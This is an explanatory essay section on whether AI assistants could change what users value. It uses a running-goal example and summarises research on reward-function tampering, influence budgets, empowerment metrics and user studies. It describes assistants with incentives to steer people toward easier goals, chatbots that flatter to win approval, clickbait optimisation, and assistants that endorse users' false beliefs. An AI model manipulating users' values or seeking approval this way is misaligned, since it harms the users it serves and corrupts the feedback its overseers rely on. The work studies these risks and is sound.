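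On the revealing reading, the streak could come to be worth 10 only if Ana already had values that made it worth that much. The causal and constitutive readings both allow it to become worth 10 without such values. But even if the revealing reading is true, the problem can arise in practice, because a learner may mistake persistence for value, as the learner did in the restaurant game.

Scoring both goals by her earlier values removes the incentive, but it can also count against goals that would be good for her. Suppose the assistant suggests helping at a children's running club instead. Ana expects to be bored and values the goal at 2, but she would come to love it and value it at 10, again with a 95 per cent chance of success. A friend who talked her into it would probably have done her a favour, but the numbers are the same as for the streak, so her earlier values count against the club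 too.

### Putting the reward function inside the model

Carroll and colleagues developed a formal model for problems like this. To the usual state of the world, s, and the assistant's action, a, they add a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the assistant's action can change θ as well as s:

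T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′. Here θ represents Ana's goal, which the assistant's suggestion can change. A completed streak then has two scores, one from Ana before the change and one from Ana after it. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Somebody then has to decide which evaluations count.

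In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates seeing them at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step onwards.

This seems plainly wrong, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, as the running club does. They conclude that the structure alone may not determine which standard is correct.

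### Eight standards for the assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system. The table applies them to the streak, assuming that Ana would keep her marathon goal if the assistant left her alone.

| Objective | Evaluations that count | Does it favour suggesting the streak? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Yes | It rewards making her easier to satisfy |
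| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Yes | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | No | It can lock in values she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the assistant | No | It gives no credit for helping her values improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, as long as the assistant does not alter how they develop | No | It may leave the assistant little to do |
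| Myopic reward | Her evaluation of the next step only | Only if the suggestion itself pleases her | Quick forms of influence still pay |
| Privileged reward | Those of one reward function that the designer considers correct | It depends on the function | Somebody has to choose the function |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | No | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time optimise something close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues study simple settings in which a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first. They prove that if the system can get more reward per step after changing her reward function than it ever could without changing it, then changing it maximises real-time reward over a long enough period.

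For example, suppose that talking Ana out of the marathon would irritate her enough to subtract 20 units, but each season afterwards would score 9.5 instead of 4. An assistant that looks three seasons ahead would count a gain of only 16.5 and would not try to dissuade her, while one that looks four seasons ahead would count a gain of 22 and would try.

Making the assistant short-sighted would prevent this, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so optimizing only for the next click encourages it. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

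Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. Such training gives chatbots an incentive to win people's approval by any available means, including flattery.

Using initial reward gives the assistant no incentive to change the standard it is judged by, but it can hold people back. If a therapy chatbot learns what its user values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

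A learner can also push people into lives they will dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial values would persuade him to start writing and then keep him writing, although he would rate every later step at −10.

ParetoUD is their own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that, for every θ the person could reach,

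expected total of R_θ with the assistant ≥ expected total of R_θ if it does nothing

The streak fails the test because it lowers the total from 4 to 1.9 by Ana's present values, and the running club fails for the same reason. Coaching that raises her chance of running four hours from 40 to 50 per cent would pass, as long as the Ana who might have preferred walking lost nothing by it. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must choose one that it cannot improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings only doing nothing will pass, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system.

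### Limiting influence without forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is too cautious, because any system that people use for long will shape what they want. They would let an assistant pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. The assistant should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, move her values too far, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. She should still endorse the course of events at the end. When the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

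The limit on influence is the most relevant to Ana. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the values she is expected to have at time t with the assistant and those she would have under some baseline, such as no assistant or a human coach. The constraint is

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is a total budget and δ is a cap. Suppose we measure Δ once a week. If the assistant makes the streak worth 8 units more to Ana for six weeks, it uses up 48 units of the budget. If it makes the running club worth just 1 unit more for a year, it uses up 52. The budget therefore penalises lasting changes most heavily, and those may be the ones she is gladdest about. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to slow change down, but as they write it, it limits how far her values can be from the baseline, however gradually they got there.

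The endorsement constraint would not rule out the streak, since Ana would value it by the time anyone asked her. The belief constraint would at least stop the assistant from telling her that walking would prepare her for a four-hour marathon. Kanwal and Tran leave others to set the limits and the baseline, and they recognise that staying close to the baseline would be a mistake for someone with an addiction.

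### Do existing systems change what people pursue?

The most direct evidence about goals comes from a randomised trial of Leon, a chatbot career coach. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*) assigned 517 employed adults to talk to Leon, answer written questions on similar topics, or have no help. All of them had to set three career goals for the coming month. The researchers analysed 323 who completed the study.

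Among people who talked to Leon, 40.3 per cent of goals had nothing to do with careers, compared with 10.6 per cent among those who answered the written questions and 13.2 per cent among those who had no help. Leon's users also set much more specific goals, which averaged 2.04 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.85 and 0.75 for the other two groups. Two weeks later, they reported more progress than people who had no help (3.45 compared with 3.02 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more than people who answered the questions.

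So a conversation of about 20 minutes can change which goals people write down, but it is less clear that it changed what they cared about. The developers had told Leon to follow users' own priorities, so Leon may have released people from an instruction that the other groups obeyed. The three groups did not differ in how committed they were or in how far they pursued their goals for their own reasons. The comparison of goal types was also exploratory and relied on a language model to classify the goals. A related experiment with 543 people, *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), likewise found that guidance from a chatbot improved the quality of people's goals but not their commitment.

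Leon did make people feel more accountable for their goals than either alternative did. Feeling accountable is useful if the goal is good, but an assistant that suggested the streak could use that feeling to keep Ana walking.

There is more evidence about whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of the 529 people who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of the 415 who had talked to a human.

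The AI did not produce most of this gap of 25 percentage points. The group sizes that Shi and colleagues report imply that about 68 per cent of the people who talked to the AI had already chosen it before the conversation, as had 62 per cent of those who talked to a human. The AI's share therefore rose by about 2 points in the first group and fell by about 17 in the second. Everyone in the experiment talked to either the AI or a human, so we can't tell how the choices would have changed without a conversation.

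After talking to the AI, people also rated it as much more supportive than they had expected. They may have learned what it was like, as Ana learns from a split time, without coming to value anything new.

In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. This is better evidence of a lasting shift than answers given straight after a single chat. But everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the randomised comparison is between conversation topics, not between using it and going without.

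Recommender systems have far more users, but evidence that they change lasting tastes is thinner. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix's recommender optimises signs of engagement, such as plays and thumbs ratings, because these help predict whether members will stay. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which researchers made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. They designed it to measure how recommendations divert viewing from one title to another, but a viewer may watch whatever is at the top of the screen without coming to like it any better.

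A provider can also keep people pursuing the goals it prefers without changing their values. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a consumer who learns what she likes from the difference between the enjoyment she expected and the enjoyment she got. Suppose Ana thinks running is worth 5 to her and company is worth 3, when the true figures are 3 and 5. If an app offers her only group runs, she expects 8 and gets 8. She is never surprised, so she never discovers that she would be just as happy in a choir.

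None of these experiments measured whether a system led people to adopt easier goals and then value them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, looked for related harm. It reports that some users ended relationships or moved home because of false beliefs that an assistant had endorsed, and that others regretted sending messages an assistant had drafted. It found no confirmed case of an assistant distorting a user's values, but its method depends on users recognising the harm themselves, and someone whose values had changed might not recognise any harm.

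### Keeping many goals within reach

An assistant would have less reason to steer Ana if its score didn't depend on which goal she had. Heitzig and Potham use this idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and a revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They think that people's actual goals change too much, and are too hard to identify, for a machine to rely on them. Their assistant instead tries to keep a wide range of goals that a person might have attainable.

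For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the chance that Ana would reach it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

I = log₂ [C(g₁)² + C(g₂)² + …]

in units called bits. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2. If she can choose among four goals and be sure of reaching any of them, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Squaring favours reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses puts four outcomes within reach, each with a chance of one half, but gives her log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

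Suppose Ana has three possible goals and we ignore delay. She has a 40 per cent chance of running a four-hour marathon, a 60 per cent chance of passing a cello exam and a 95 per cent chance of completing the streak. The squares of these chances add up to about 1.42, so her power is 0.51 bits. Persuading her to take up the streak doesn't change her power, because each chance is calculated as if she already wanted that goal. Coaching that raises her marathon chance to 50 per cent increases her power to 0.60 bits.

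The measure still favours easy goals in another way. Raising the chance of completing the streak from 95 to 100 per cent adds 0.10 to the sum of squares, while raising the marathon chance from 40 to 45 per cent adds only 0.04. An assistant that could do only one of these would therefore help with the streak.

More options do not always mean more power on this measure, because people make mistakes when choosing from a long list. If Ana chooses noisily, with β equal to 2, and every option leads to a different goal, the best number to offer her is about six. That gives her 1.09 bits, compared with 0.65 for twenty options.

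Other researchers use an older measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an assistant that suggests code. When the next few lines are easy to predict, a programmer who types them is exercising little control, so the assistant should write them and stop where she has a real decision to make. It learns to do this from the longest suggestions to which a language model assigns a combined probability above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5, the suggestion stops after three words, because their combined probability is about 0.65 and adding the fourth would reduce it to about 0.06.

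In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The assistant never had to infer what program they were trying to write. But an afternoon of writing code is a much easier case than deciding how to spend a year.

Giving one person more power may also take it from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to empower its user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments. Ana's assistant might likewise keep her Sundays free by filling her brother's. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by adding up everyone's power, giving the most weight to those who have the least.

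### When a person wants fewer options

People who have committed to a goal often want to close off alternatives. In the restaurant experiments, students who were already on their way usually took the path that led to only one restaurant. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send back the borrowed cello because she keeps playing it when she should be training. Without the cello, her chance of running four hours rises from 40 to 70 per cent, but her chance of passing the exam falls from 60 per cent to zero. Her power drops slightly, from 0.51 to 0.48 bits, although she is now much more likely to get what she wants. Sending the cello back would increase her power only if it raised her marathon chance above 72 per cent.

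Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer. Ana might want to have no cello in the house, so an assistant that always refused would prevent her from achieving one of her possible goals. They show that in a simple case their assistant asks for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and then obeys. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and lose little by waiting, it asks once. Asking once seems about right for the cello. But in their answer Ana's wish is one possible goal among many, and whether it outweighs the others depends on how many of them need a cello.

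They also suggest a compromise, in which the assistant estimates which goals a person actually has and gives more weight to the likelier ones. Suppose it gives the marathon a weight of 0.8 and the other two goals 0.1 each. The weighted sum of squares is 0.25 if she keeps the cello and 0.48 if she sends it back, so the assistant now has a reason to help.

But the weights also bring back the assistant's incentive to steer Ana. If it persuaded her to adopt the streak, and expected its weights to follow her new goal, the weight of 0.8 would move from the marathon to the walks. The sum would then be 0.77, even with the cello still in the house. That is higher than any sum the assistant could reach by helping her with the goal she chose.
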